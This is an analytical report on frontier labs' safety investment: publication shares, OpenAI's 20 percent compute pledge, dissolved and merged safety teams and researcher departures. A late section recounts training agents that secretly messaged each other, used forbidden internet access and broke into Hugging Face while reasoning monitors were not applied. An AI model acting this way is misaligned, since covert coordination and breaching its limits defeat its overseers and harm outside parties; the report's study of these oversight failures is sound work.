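Safety's share can also be estimated from what researchers produce. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) gathered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. A Gemini model estimated from each title the probability that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. The study rounded the safety probability to a yes or no, then fitted a curve to each lab's share over time.

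Safety's share of publications rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind, but fell clearly at Anthropic. The fall surprised the study's author, who concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rests mostly on its work around 2023. If publications tracked effort, these trends would be evidence against the view that OpenAI neglected safety while Anthropic protected it.

There are good reasons to doubt that the study's figures accurately reflect Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on a separate alignment website, which the study did not cover. The missing items include work on whether models can pass hidden traits to one another through apparently unrelated data, and a joint exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Many of these items are recent, so leaving them out could by itself produce part of the decline. Anthropic's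 product teams may also have started to publish more, a possibility acknowledged in the study.

The comparison between labs is even weaker. A paper in DeepMind's index and a post on OpenAI's front page count equally, although a company chooses its front-page posts much more selectively. DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share. All three labs leave most of their work on making frontier models more capable unpublished, which raises their safety shares. The sample is also small. OpenAI has 59 posts, about six a year, so if the Gemini model misclassified one title, safety's share for that year could change by 17 percentage points.

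Paper counts are not a good guide to team size. Shah counted similar numbers of AGI safety papers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, even though he believed Anthropic's team was much larger. He suggests that his own team at Google DeepMind may have been more productive per person, but acknowledges that outsiders can't see how much unpublished work each lab does. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* adds that the company rarely publishes on putting safety methods into practice, because that work is mostly operational and not well suited to papers.

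### Growth in the wider field

The supply of safety researchers limits how many the labs can hire, and it has grown more slowly than the labs have. According to the September 2025 estimate, about 600 people were doing technical safety research inside and outside companies, up from about 300 in 2022, a growth rate of roughly 26 percent a year. With policy and advocacy included, the field grew from 400 people to 1,100. Both totals are probably too low because they cover organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety and miss many university researchers who study the same problems under other names.

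Google DeepMind's team was growing by nearly 40 percent a year, so its share of the world's safety researchers was rising even if it was becoming a smaller part of its own company. Staff counts also leave out people the labs helped train but did not employ. Shah reports that about ten members of his team supervised some 50 outside researchers over a year, and that those researchers produced about 25 papers.

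### When AI systems do the work

All of these counts measure work by the number of people doing it, which is becoming less accurate as Claude does more of Anthropic's research. Epoch AI estimates that by the autumn, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling about every month.

Because AI agents can increase each researcher's output, headcount may badly understate how much safety work a lab does. Safety's share of the lab's total work changes only if safety researchers gain more or less from the agents than their colleagues do. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, 50 of them in safety. If AI triples everyone's output, the safety team does the work of 150 people and the lab does the work of 3,000, so the share is still 5 percent. If AI triples output in safety but multiplies it by six elsewhere, the share falls to 2.6 percent. If those multipliers are reversed,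 it rises to 9.5 percent.

It is hard to know which case is most accurate. Capability work often has a clear score, such as how fast a program runs or how many test problems a model solves, and agents do well when they can check their own progress. It is much harder to score whether a model is hiding its intentions. But some safety work automates well. For example, Google DeepMind's Gemini Safety team was doing a lot of automated red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) in 2024.

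The labs' plans favour capability work. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share-sale document, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems improve their successors. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If it succeeds, its safety staff would have more models and experiments to check.

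Extra safety research, whether people or agents do it, helps only if the rest of the lab adopts the results. In a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Wiblin, Shah argued that getting safety work implemented inside a company with competing demands is harder than working out what work to do, and that it depends on the product and engineering teams as well as on the number of safety researchers.

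## Compute and money promised for safety and what was delivered

As AI agents take over more of the research, a safety team's output increasingly depends on how many chips its employer lets it use. OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety in July 2023, when it pledged a fifth of what it had secured by then. People who knew the work of the team it was mainly meant for say the team never received anything close to that. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it excluded compute secured later, and OpenAI's compute has since grown about fourfold a year.

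### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. In it, OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend.

The plan needed a lot of compute because OpenAI wanted to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then run it at great scale to align more capable systems. To do this, the team would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and would deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods caught them.

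Three details of the announcement became important later. The pledge covered compute "secured to date", which fixed the amount in July 2023, and its four years run until July 2027. OpenAI also expected "many teams to contribute", so it did not reserve all the compute for Superalignment. But it described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on making products like ChatGPT safe, which suggests the compute was not for that work.

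### What the team received

OpenAI broke up Superalignment after ten months. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported for Fortune that six people familiar with the team's work said it had never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got a far smaller allocation in the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could request "flex" compute, but managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

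The team still did some research, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But one source said the shortage of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired chief executive Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its compute. The sixth said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, OpenAI was already falling short within a few months of making the pledge, while Sutskever, its chief scientist, was still leading the team.

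All six of Fortune's sources spoke anonymously, for fear of losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told the US Senate that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. These accounts agree but may not be independent, because former colleagues talk to one another and Fortune's sources may include people who also spoke publicly. None of the accounts includes a figure for what the team received.

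### The dispute over what was promised

According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It might have meant 20 percent of the July 2023 compute in each of the four years, 5 percent in each year, or even 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI would have owed the team almost nothing before July 2026, and the small allocations of 2023 and 2024 would not have broken the promise. The sources' evidence rules out 20 percent a year but does not settle whether the team was getting 5 percent or 1 percent.

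In the summer of 2024, a group of US senators wrote to OpenAI about its safety practices. In the letter, published by Senator Schatz's office, they asked what steps the company was taking to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research or, if it was not doing so, what percentage it was dedicating. Chief strategy officer Jason Kwon replied that OpenAI continued to uphold the commitment and had always meant it for safety work across the company. Altman restated the pledge in a social media post on 1 August, NDTV reports.

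| Statement | 20 percent of what | For what work |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | Compute secured by July 2023 | Superintelligence alignment, with many teams contributing |
| Letter to senators, 2024 | Compute secured by July 2023 | AI safety across the company |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | "the computing resources", with no date | Safety efforts "across the entire company" |

OpenAI was right that it had never reserved the compute for a single team. But "safety efforts" is much broader than superintelligence alignment, and could include the work on existing products that the 2023 announcement had treated as separate. Altman also left out "secured to date", so a reader could easily think he was promising a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would ever have.

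Technically, OpenAI has until July 2027 to supply the promised amount, and it has not published how much it has supplied so far. Its growth has made the amount easier to supply each year.

### How a fixed amount shrinks as a share

If a lab's compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, 20 percent of its original stock equals 20/*g*^*t* percent of its stock after *t* years. The table shows this percentage for fourfold growth and, for comparison, threefold growth.

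| Years after the pledge | Share if compute grows fourfold a year | Share if compute grows threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 5% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 1.25% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.31% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 0.08% | 0.25% |

A pledge of 20 percent of all future compute would stay at 20 percent in every row. If compute grows smoothly by a factor of four each year, a lab uses about 184 times as much over four years as its original chips could supply in one year, because (4⁴ − 1)/ln 4 ≈ 184. A fifth of that total is nearly 37 years' use of the original chips, while a fifth of the original chips running for all four years supplies only 0.8 years' use. The pledge many people thought they had heard would therefore have provided about 46 times as much compute as the one OpenAI made, even on the generous reading of 20 percent of the original chips every year.

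Fourfold growth fits what is known about OpenAI. The company has disclosed that its data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that this was equivalent to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Computing power grew faster than electricity use because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI calls the estimates tentative and warns against drawing a stable trend from so few years. But outside forecasts pointed to roughly another fourfold rise in 2026.

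There is no comparable estimate for July 2023. Extending the same growth rate back by half a year suggests that OpenAI had about 50,000 H100s, so the pledge would have covered about 10,000. That is 2.5 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 and 0.6 percent at the end of 2025. "Secured" might also include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Even if it had signed contracts by July 2023 for everything it was using at the end of 2024, which is a generous assumption, the pledge would have covered 80,000 H100s, or under 5 percent of its compute at the end of 2025.

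Ten thousand H100s was still a lot for one research effort. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour for similar chips. At that price, running 10,000 of them all year costs $130 million to $260 million, or about $5 million to $10 million for each of the roughly 25 people left on Superalignment when it closed. Someone who thinks safety work is mostly discovery could reasonably have called this a serious commitment in 2023, regardless of what happened to safety's share of compute.

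The same estimate makes the refusals look worse. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 at about $5 billion, so supplying a fifth of the July 2023 compute stock all year would have taken roughly 3 to 5 percent of that spending. OpenAI could have supplied this much without giving up its main research programme, though a company with enough money can still be short of chips, and other teams presumably wanted the same ones.

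### Safety's share of compute at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, while AI-driven research and development took about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The two categories may overlap, since AI agents can also work on safety. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if the labs agree to slow down together, so it does not present the July split as a target.

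Anthropic's safety compute could be a small share of its total compute and still cost a lot. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that figure for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. If all of the 2026 expense went to research and the July week was typical, safety research would have cost roughly $540 million in those six months. If half went to research, an assumption used only for illustration, it would have cost about $270 million. Even at the lower figure, Anthropic's safety research would cost more than twice as much per year as running the chips OpenAI pledged.

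These numbers come from Anthropic's share prospectus, but its expense line for compute and infrastructure does not show how much went to safety. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down how much it is willing to pay for safety. A company selling shares has a reason to do so, so the prospectus is a poor guide to how much Anthropic intends to spend on safety.

In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to compute use, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). The similarity to the figure in its 2023 pledge is a coincidence. With a 20 percent overhead, a job that needed 100 chips now needs 120, so monitoring uses a sixth of that job's compute and none of the compute for unmonitored jobs. The monitoring is for current models, whereas the 2023 pledge was for research on controlling future ones.

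Under Altman's broader wording, however, OpenAI could count monitoring towards the pledge. If monitoring adds a 20 percent overhead, work that uses 50,000 H100s needs another 10,000, which equals the estimated pledge. At the end of 2025, 50,000 H100s was about 3 percent of OpenAI's compute. OpenAI could therefore meet the restated pledge with monitoring it now needs, without adding any compute for long-range alignment research.

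There is no known public figure for the share of compute that OpenAI or Google DeepMind gives to safety research. Denain and Wu estimate that only about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training of released models. The other $4.5 billion or so paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and other development work. That remainder includes safety research, but outsiders can't tell whether safety's share is 1 percent or 10.

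### Grants to outside researchers

Labs also fund outside safety research. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropists in setting up an AI Safety Fund with a little over $10 million. That December, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for academics, students and nonprofits working on the alignment of superhuman AI, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. No complete public tally of such grants is known for any frontier lab, so these two programmes give only a rough idea of the scale.

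That scale is tiny compared with the labs' spending on compute. OpenAI's $10 million programme equalled 0.2 percent of the company's estimated spending on research compute in 2024, or less than an average day's spending. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. At that rate, it would spend $10 million in less than two hours. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, according to Forlini (2026).

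The comparison slightly understates the value of the grants, because most university research spending goes to salaries. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, $10 million pays for 50 of them for a year, twice as many as Superalignment had at the end. But a grant of that size can't pay for experiments as large as a frontier lab's. For some safety research, a small fraction of a lab's chips would be worth far more than its cash grants.

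### Why safety compute is hard to audit

Compute spent on safety can be hard to count because the same research can also improve a lab's products. For example, a safety team might train a model to find mistakes in programs written by other models, so that people can supervise programs too long for them to check. The lab can also use that model to grade a coding model's practice answers, which makes the next coding model better and more profitable. OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher raised the same difficulty, since an AI system that can do alignment research can probably do most other AI research too. An auditor can look up who ran an experiment and how many chips it used, but the lab may not decide how to use the results until months later.

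A lab's reported safety share depends on how it counts work that helps both safety and capabilities. If 4 percent of its compute goes to work that helps only safety and another 10 percent to work that helps both, the lab can report any share from 4 to 14 percent without falsifying its figures.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company support audits by logging all of its computing jobs, with the chip-hours used and details such as the user, chip type and model. The company would then sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals. They do not think this basic version could withstand a company that wanted to cheat, but they argue that with further measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even under strong pressure.

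That may be good enough to verify large cuts in capability research, which is their purpose. Their example is a cut from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent. But that accuracy may not be good enough to check a small safety budget. If the 6 percent is a share of all compute, the possible error is about as large as everything Anthropic reported spending on safety research.

In Gan's model, a lab loses little by committing a fixed share of compute to safety before knowing how well safety research will work, unless that research also advances capability. On that evidence, OpenAI's decision to set a number in 2023, before it knew what the research would need, was not in itself a mistake.

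### A minimum share with published results

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 set of proposals for American regulation, recommends that the government require each frontier company to spend a minimum share of its compute on "transparent" safety research or donate that compute to outside safety nonprofits. Auditors would check that the company had published the results and code, so that they would not have to decide whether an experiment really concerned safety.

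The rule relies on self-interest, because a company that used this compute to make its models more capable would pay the whole cost while its competitors got the benefit. Anyone could also spot a flagrant abuse in the published work. The AI Futures Project credits the idea to Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic.

The minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies effectively spent it all on capability. Once the rules seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress, the government would raise it to perhaps 25 percent. Because the minimum is a share of current compute, it would keep pace with growth, which OpenAI's pledge did not. Five percent of a $50 billion compute bill is $2.5 billion a year, or 250 times OpenAI's 2023 grant programme.

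Anthropic might not meet even the starting level. If half of its compute goes to research, the July estimate implies that safety research gets 3 percent of the total, and some of that is presumably unpublished. Meeting a 25 percent minimum would then require about eight times the current share.

The main objection is that publication could make the research less useful. A company that has to publish everything will keep its best models and production code out of its safety experiments, because competitors would learn from them. Researchers might then study older or simplified systems and miss the faults of its best models. The AI Futures Project accepts this and suggests exceptions, for example for code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could also ask auditors, who would see the full records, for permission to withhold more. Each exception makes the research more relevant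 but also makes it easier for the company to hide useful capability work.

Published safety research can also speed up capability progress. In its projections, the AI Futures Project assumes that reserving at least 25 percent of compute for safety helps capability as much as giving another 5 percent directly to capability research. The full proposal reserves 70 percent of compute for customers and leaves 5 percent for capability research, so this side effect would double the effective compute for capability research.

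That package takes compute from capability research because it is also meant to slow development. A safety minimum alone would not need to take compute from capability research. Gan finds that if a lab takes the extra compute from customers and spends it early, the risk of catastrophe is within one percentage point of the risk under the best tested rule that also cuts capability research. This holds whether the risk at full speed is 75 percent or 25 percent. In the 25 percent case, the risk falls to 14 percent. The result depends on the model's assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, and customers would have to accept less service.

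The AI Futures Project considers one alternative competitive with its own proposal. Companies could keep their safety research private while outside auditors checked that the compute went to safety and estimated how much each company would gain from any capability insights. The government would adjust the minimum according to those gains. Safety teams could then experiment on the newest models without revealing secrets, but the auditors would again have to judge which research counts as safety, and the company would know far more about that research than they would.

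## OpenAI's dissolved and merged safety teams

After it stopped looking for a new head of its trust and safety division, OpenAI split the division's work among three groups in 2023, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023). Safety Systems would work on releasing models safely, Preparedness would assess their risks, and Superalignment, the team that OpenAI's compute pledge was mainly meant for, would study how to align AI that surpasses human intelligence.

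By August 2026 OpenAI had closed Superalignment and two smaller teams, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. It had also placed Safety Systems under a research executive and divided up the Preparedness team's work.

| Team | Task | Lifespan | Known size | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Aligning AI much smarter than people | July 2023 to May 2024 | About 25 at the end | Closed; staff reassigned |
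| AGI Readiness | Preparing OpenAI and society for AGI | Until October 2024 | Unknown | Closed; staff spread among other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission | September 2024 to early 2026 | 6 or 7 | Closed; staff reassigned |
| Safety Systems | Safeguards and tests for models | Since 2023 | Unknown | Under a vice-president of research and safety since July 2026 |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | Since October 2023 | Unknown | Work divided by subject in July 2026; OpenAI denies disbanding it |

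### The three closed teams

OpenAI had given Superalignment four years to solve the core technical problems of its field. It closed the team in 2024 and reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members. If Shah was right that OpenAI's AGI safety staff had been about the same size as Google DeepMind's, those 25 people were probably most of OpenAI's long-range safety researchers.

Altman and Brockman responded to Leike's public criticism with a different plan, which Kahn describes as putting much more effort into testing the models OpenAI was developing and less into theoretical ways of making future models safe. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". OpenAI had founded Superalignment because it expected its existing methods to fail on superhuman systems, whose work people can't reliably judge. Thorough testing of current models doesn't solve that problem,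 though it may reveal early signs of it.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said that other teams were doing some of the research of Superalignment and AGI Readiness, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. "Some" could mean most of it or very little. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports that OpenAI declined that month to comment on its current approach to aligning AGI.

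AGI Readiness worked on policies to help OpenAI and the world prepare for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving and that OpenAI was disbanding the team. Meyer (2024) reports in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that the team's economists went to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Brundage didn't say where the others went, and the company's statement was about his plans for independent research. He thought that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, so by his assessment the team's job was unfinished. The economists could easily join another economics group, but it is less clear who took over the job of telling management that the company was unprepared.

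Altman had announced Mission Alignment a month earlier, with Joshua Achiam as its leader. Descriptions of its task differ. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, it promoted the company's mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own description of the task as keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Seven people promoting a mission could hardly have replaced Superalignment, a research programme that was supposed to need a fifth of the company's 2023 compute, though The Next Web calls the team its successor.

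OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment in early 2026 and made Achiam its "chief futurist". A spokesperson said the team's six or seven members would do similar work in their new roles, according to Çıtak (2026).

The closed teams had about 32 known members in total, few compared with OpenAI's whole safety staff, which Kolter put at about 200. That matches Mentat's figure, and Kolter's testimony suggests it includes Safety Systems, Preparedness, an alignment team, a team that writes the rules for how models should behave, and several groups of investigators. A list of dissolved teams therefore doesn't show that OpenAI cut its safety staff. But Superalignment and AGI Readiness both dealt with systems that didn't exist yet, and with each closure that work lost a leader who could argue for it.

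### Safety Systems under a research executive

OpenAI also merged teams without ending their work. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality* reports that in August 2025 chief research officer Mark Chen moved Model Behavior, a group of about 14 researchers who shaped how models interact with people, into the larger team that improves models after their initial training.

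A bigger merger followed in July 2026. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, told staff he was leaving. Chen announced that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese. OpenAI had just launched GPT-5.6, which it said showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models.

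Chen explained to staff in the memo that faster releases had given OpenAI "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before" (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*).

Faster model releases might favour a merger. Suppose a separate safety team needs two weeks to review each finished model. The review takes up a small part of the cycle if the lab releases a model every six months, but nearly half if it releases one every month, which leaves the team little time to follow up on what it found before the next model arrives. Safety staff who work on a model throughout its training can do much of the review before the lab sets a launch date.

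Shorter cycles also mean that a safety manager may have to ask for delays more often, and at OpenAI that manager now reports to someone responsible for both safety and research. Glaese's background in alignment probably makes her more willing to listen, but her successor may have a different background.

### Was Preparedness disbanded?

OpenAI formed its Preparedness team in October 2023 to reduce "catastrophic risks" from AI, including nuclear threats (Roth, 2023, *OpenAI forms new team to assess 'catastrophic risks' of AI*). The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework made the team responsible for research, evaluations, monitoring and forecasting for all the catastrophic risks it covered. The team was to report regularly to the Safety Advisory Group, a separate internal committee that would consider the evidence, and to coordinate with other teams, including Superalignment.

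The Preparedness team changed leaders often. Aleksander Mądry, who set it up, led it until July 2024, when OpenAI gave him another research job, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had left the post by April 2025. Around then, OpenAI consolidated "all governance" of safety under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, a spokesperson told Obsolete for *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic in February 2026 and ran Preparedness for about five months. The team may therefore have lost some of its standing well before the summer of 2026.

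The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web, which had repeated the story, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first.

Both sides agree that different people now lead the work on different risks. The spokesperson said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain, whom the company now calls its head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost their job. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

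OpenAI and The Next Web disagree about whether the people doing this work still make up a team. The Next Web's original article objected that no single team had a full view of the risks any more. OpenAI's reply partly answers this, because Jain should have that view if all three leaders report to her. But she also manages other safety work, whereas a head of Preparedness could work full-time on catastrophic risks and might notice dangerous combinations that specialists would miss, such as a model that is only moderately good at hacking but can improve itself quickly. Knowing whether one person still prepares a combined assessment of each model would be more useful than knowing whether the team's name survives.

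OpenAI has kept the framework so far, and in May described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). But people have to test the models, so the framework's value depends on those who now do the team's work.

CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that the change to Preparedness came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The wider reorganisation can't have been a reaction to the attack, because Chen wrote his memo more than a week before OpenAI discovered the attack. The Preparedness change came after the discovery, but OpenAI may have planned it earlier.

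### Who can stop a release

On paper, OpenAI's safety teams don't make the final decision on a release, whichever executive they report to. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group can endorse a release or ask for more tests or stronger protections.

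The board's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, sits above the leadership. OpenAI announced it in May 2024, the month Superalignment closed. That September, the company said it would become an independent committee of the board (Peters, *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*). OpenAI (2025) wrote in an update on its voluntary commitments that the committee "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved".

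The merger left this formal power where it was, but it may have changed which risks the people who hold it hear about. A board committee can act only on risks it knows about. If a biologist's warning has to pass through Jain and then Glaese before it reaches the Safety Advisory Group, either of them could tone it down. The merger reduces independence much less if the biologist can write to the group directly. It is unclear from public accounts of the reorganisation which route a warning would take. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reports that Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026, so the Safety Advisory Group may have changed as well.

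The board committee's chair testified at the trial that it had formally delayed a model release, Lopatto and Field report. This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what management proposes. But outsiders don't know how long the delay lasted or whether management opposed it, and the evidence is weaker if management wanted the delay too.

Formal authority can also fail in practice. Another witness, former employee Rosie Campbell, testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Campbell didn't think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents while the stakes were low, with safety processes that people could rely on everyone to follow.

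### The warning signs before the Hugging Face attack

The Hugging Face attack is a rare example of how OpenAI's safety organisation worked under pressure, and most of the events took place before the July merger. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents in training that were supposed to be working in isolation began leaving each other messages in an internal software store in May. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

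The information didn't reach the people who needed it. In early July the agents' activity caused the software store to fail. The leaders who dealt with the failure didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. Staff rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the board, and cybersecurity tests resumed. By 8 July agents had built a new board, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July.

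Supporters of integration can cite this as evidence. OpenAI still had a Preparedness team, and Safety Systems had its own head for most of this time, yet six weeks after a warning in late May, the company had not responded adequately. OpenAI also had software that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The company used it on many of its main training runs and most internal work by coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. A manager in charge of both research and safety might have noticed that the tests were not being monitored.

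But a merger wouldn't have been enough, because staff also needed clear rules about whom to tell and who could stop the agents. OpenAI says it is now clarifying those rules. For the most severe alerts, it expects the people on call to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This could work whether those people belong to a research team or a separate safety department, because they don't have to persuade a manager before they act.

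### Evidence that would test the merger

Fixing a serious fault before launch requires safety staff to find it in time and someone with enough authority to act on it. Integrating safety staff should help them find faults, but keeping them independent should help them get action. Suppose an integrated team finds 80 percent of serious faults before launch and gets action on half of those, while a separate team finds 50 percent and gets action on 90 percent of those. The integrated team gets 40 percent of all serious faults fixed, and the separate team gets 45 percent. These numbers are invented, and a modest change reverses the result. Managers may not resist fixing faults found early, since these are often easy to fix. If the integrated team got action on 70 percent of its findings, it would get 56 percent of all serious faults fixed.

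To judge whether integration helps OpenAI find faults, outsiders would need to know how early safety staff get access to a model and how many serious problems appear only after its release. One episode from July 2026 suggests that closeness to research is useful. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model trained for long tasks, and they saw new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. A separate team that saw the model only at a final review might also have missed these failures.

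It is harder to judge from outside whether the Safety Advisory Group can get OpenAI's leadership to act. No known public tally shows how often the group has asked for a delay or stronger safeguards, or how often the leadership has refused. Even if the leadership had accepted every request, the record would be ambiguous, because the group might avoid making recommendations it expects the leadership to reject.

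OpenAI slowed work on a model in August 2026, after the merger, but The Next Web notes that the company hasn't said who made the decision. If the specialists under Jain pushed for the slowdown and research managers resisted, that would be strong evidence that safety staff kept their influence. If top executives ordered it because they feared another public incident, it would show little about the merger. The board committee could make such cases easier to judge by publishing how many releases it delayed each year, for how long, and whether management had already agreed to wait.

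## Why safety researchers left and what their departures show

Without such figures, much of what outsiders know about conditions inside the labs comes from people who have left, often through public statements about how the lab treats safety work. Such a statement is good evidence about resourcing only if the person saw how the lab divided its staff and compute, and left because of that division. One test is whether they would have stayed if the lab had doubled its safety staff and compute. Jan Leike, the former co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, probably would have. Most of the others whose departures made the news probably would not, and some of them didn't work on safety.

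### The group that founded Anthropic

The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Dario Amodei has said in interviews that they all believed more compute would keep making models more capable, and that making them safe would take something besides scale. He has denied that they left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, and thinks it is more productive to build a company around your own vision than to keep arguing with someone else's. The group disagreed with OpenAI about how to run a lab, and OpenAI's spending on safety seems to have been only part of that disagreement.

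The field was tiny, so the people OpenAI lost were hard to replace. The industry gained a lab founded for the purpose of safety, but also another competitor. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, an extra team can raise the risk of disaster even if it is no more reckless than the others. By starting the lab, the founders may therefore have increased the risk as well as the amount of safety work done to reduce it.

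### OpenAI's losses in 2024

Leike and his co-leader Ilya Sutskever announced their departures within days of each other in May 2024. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He had also complained that his team was short of compute. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, but a month later he co-founded a rival, Safe Superintelligence, with much the same goal, which makes his stated confidence hard to take at face value. Leike joined Anthropic to continue his research.

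John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on alignment, followed Leike to Anthropic in August. He wrote that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on research. He said lack of support was not his reason for leaving, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in the field. Six months later he left Anthropic for the startup founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Lilian Weng, who had led safety work at OpenAI and left in November, also joined the startup.

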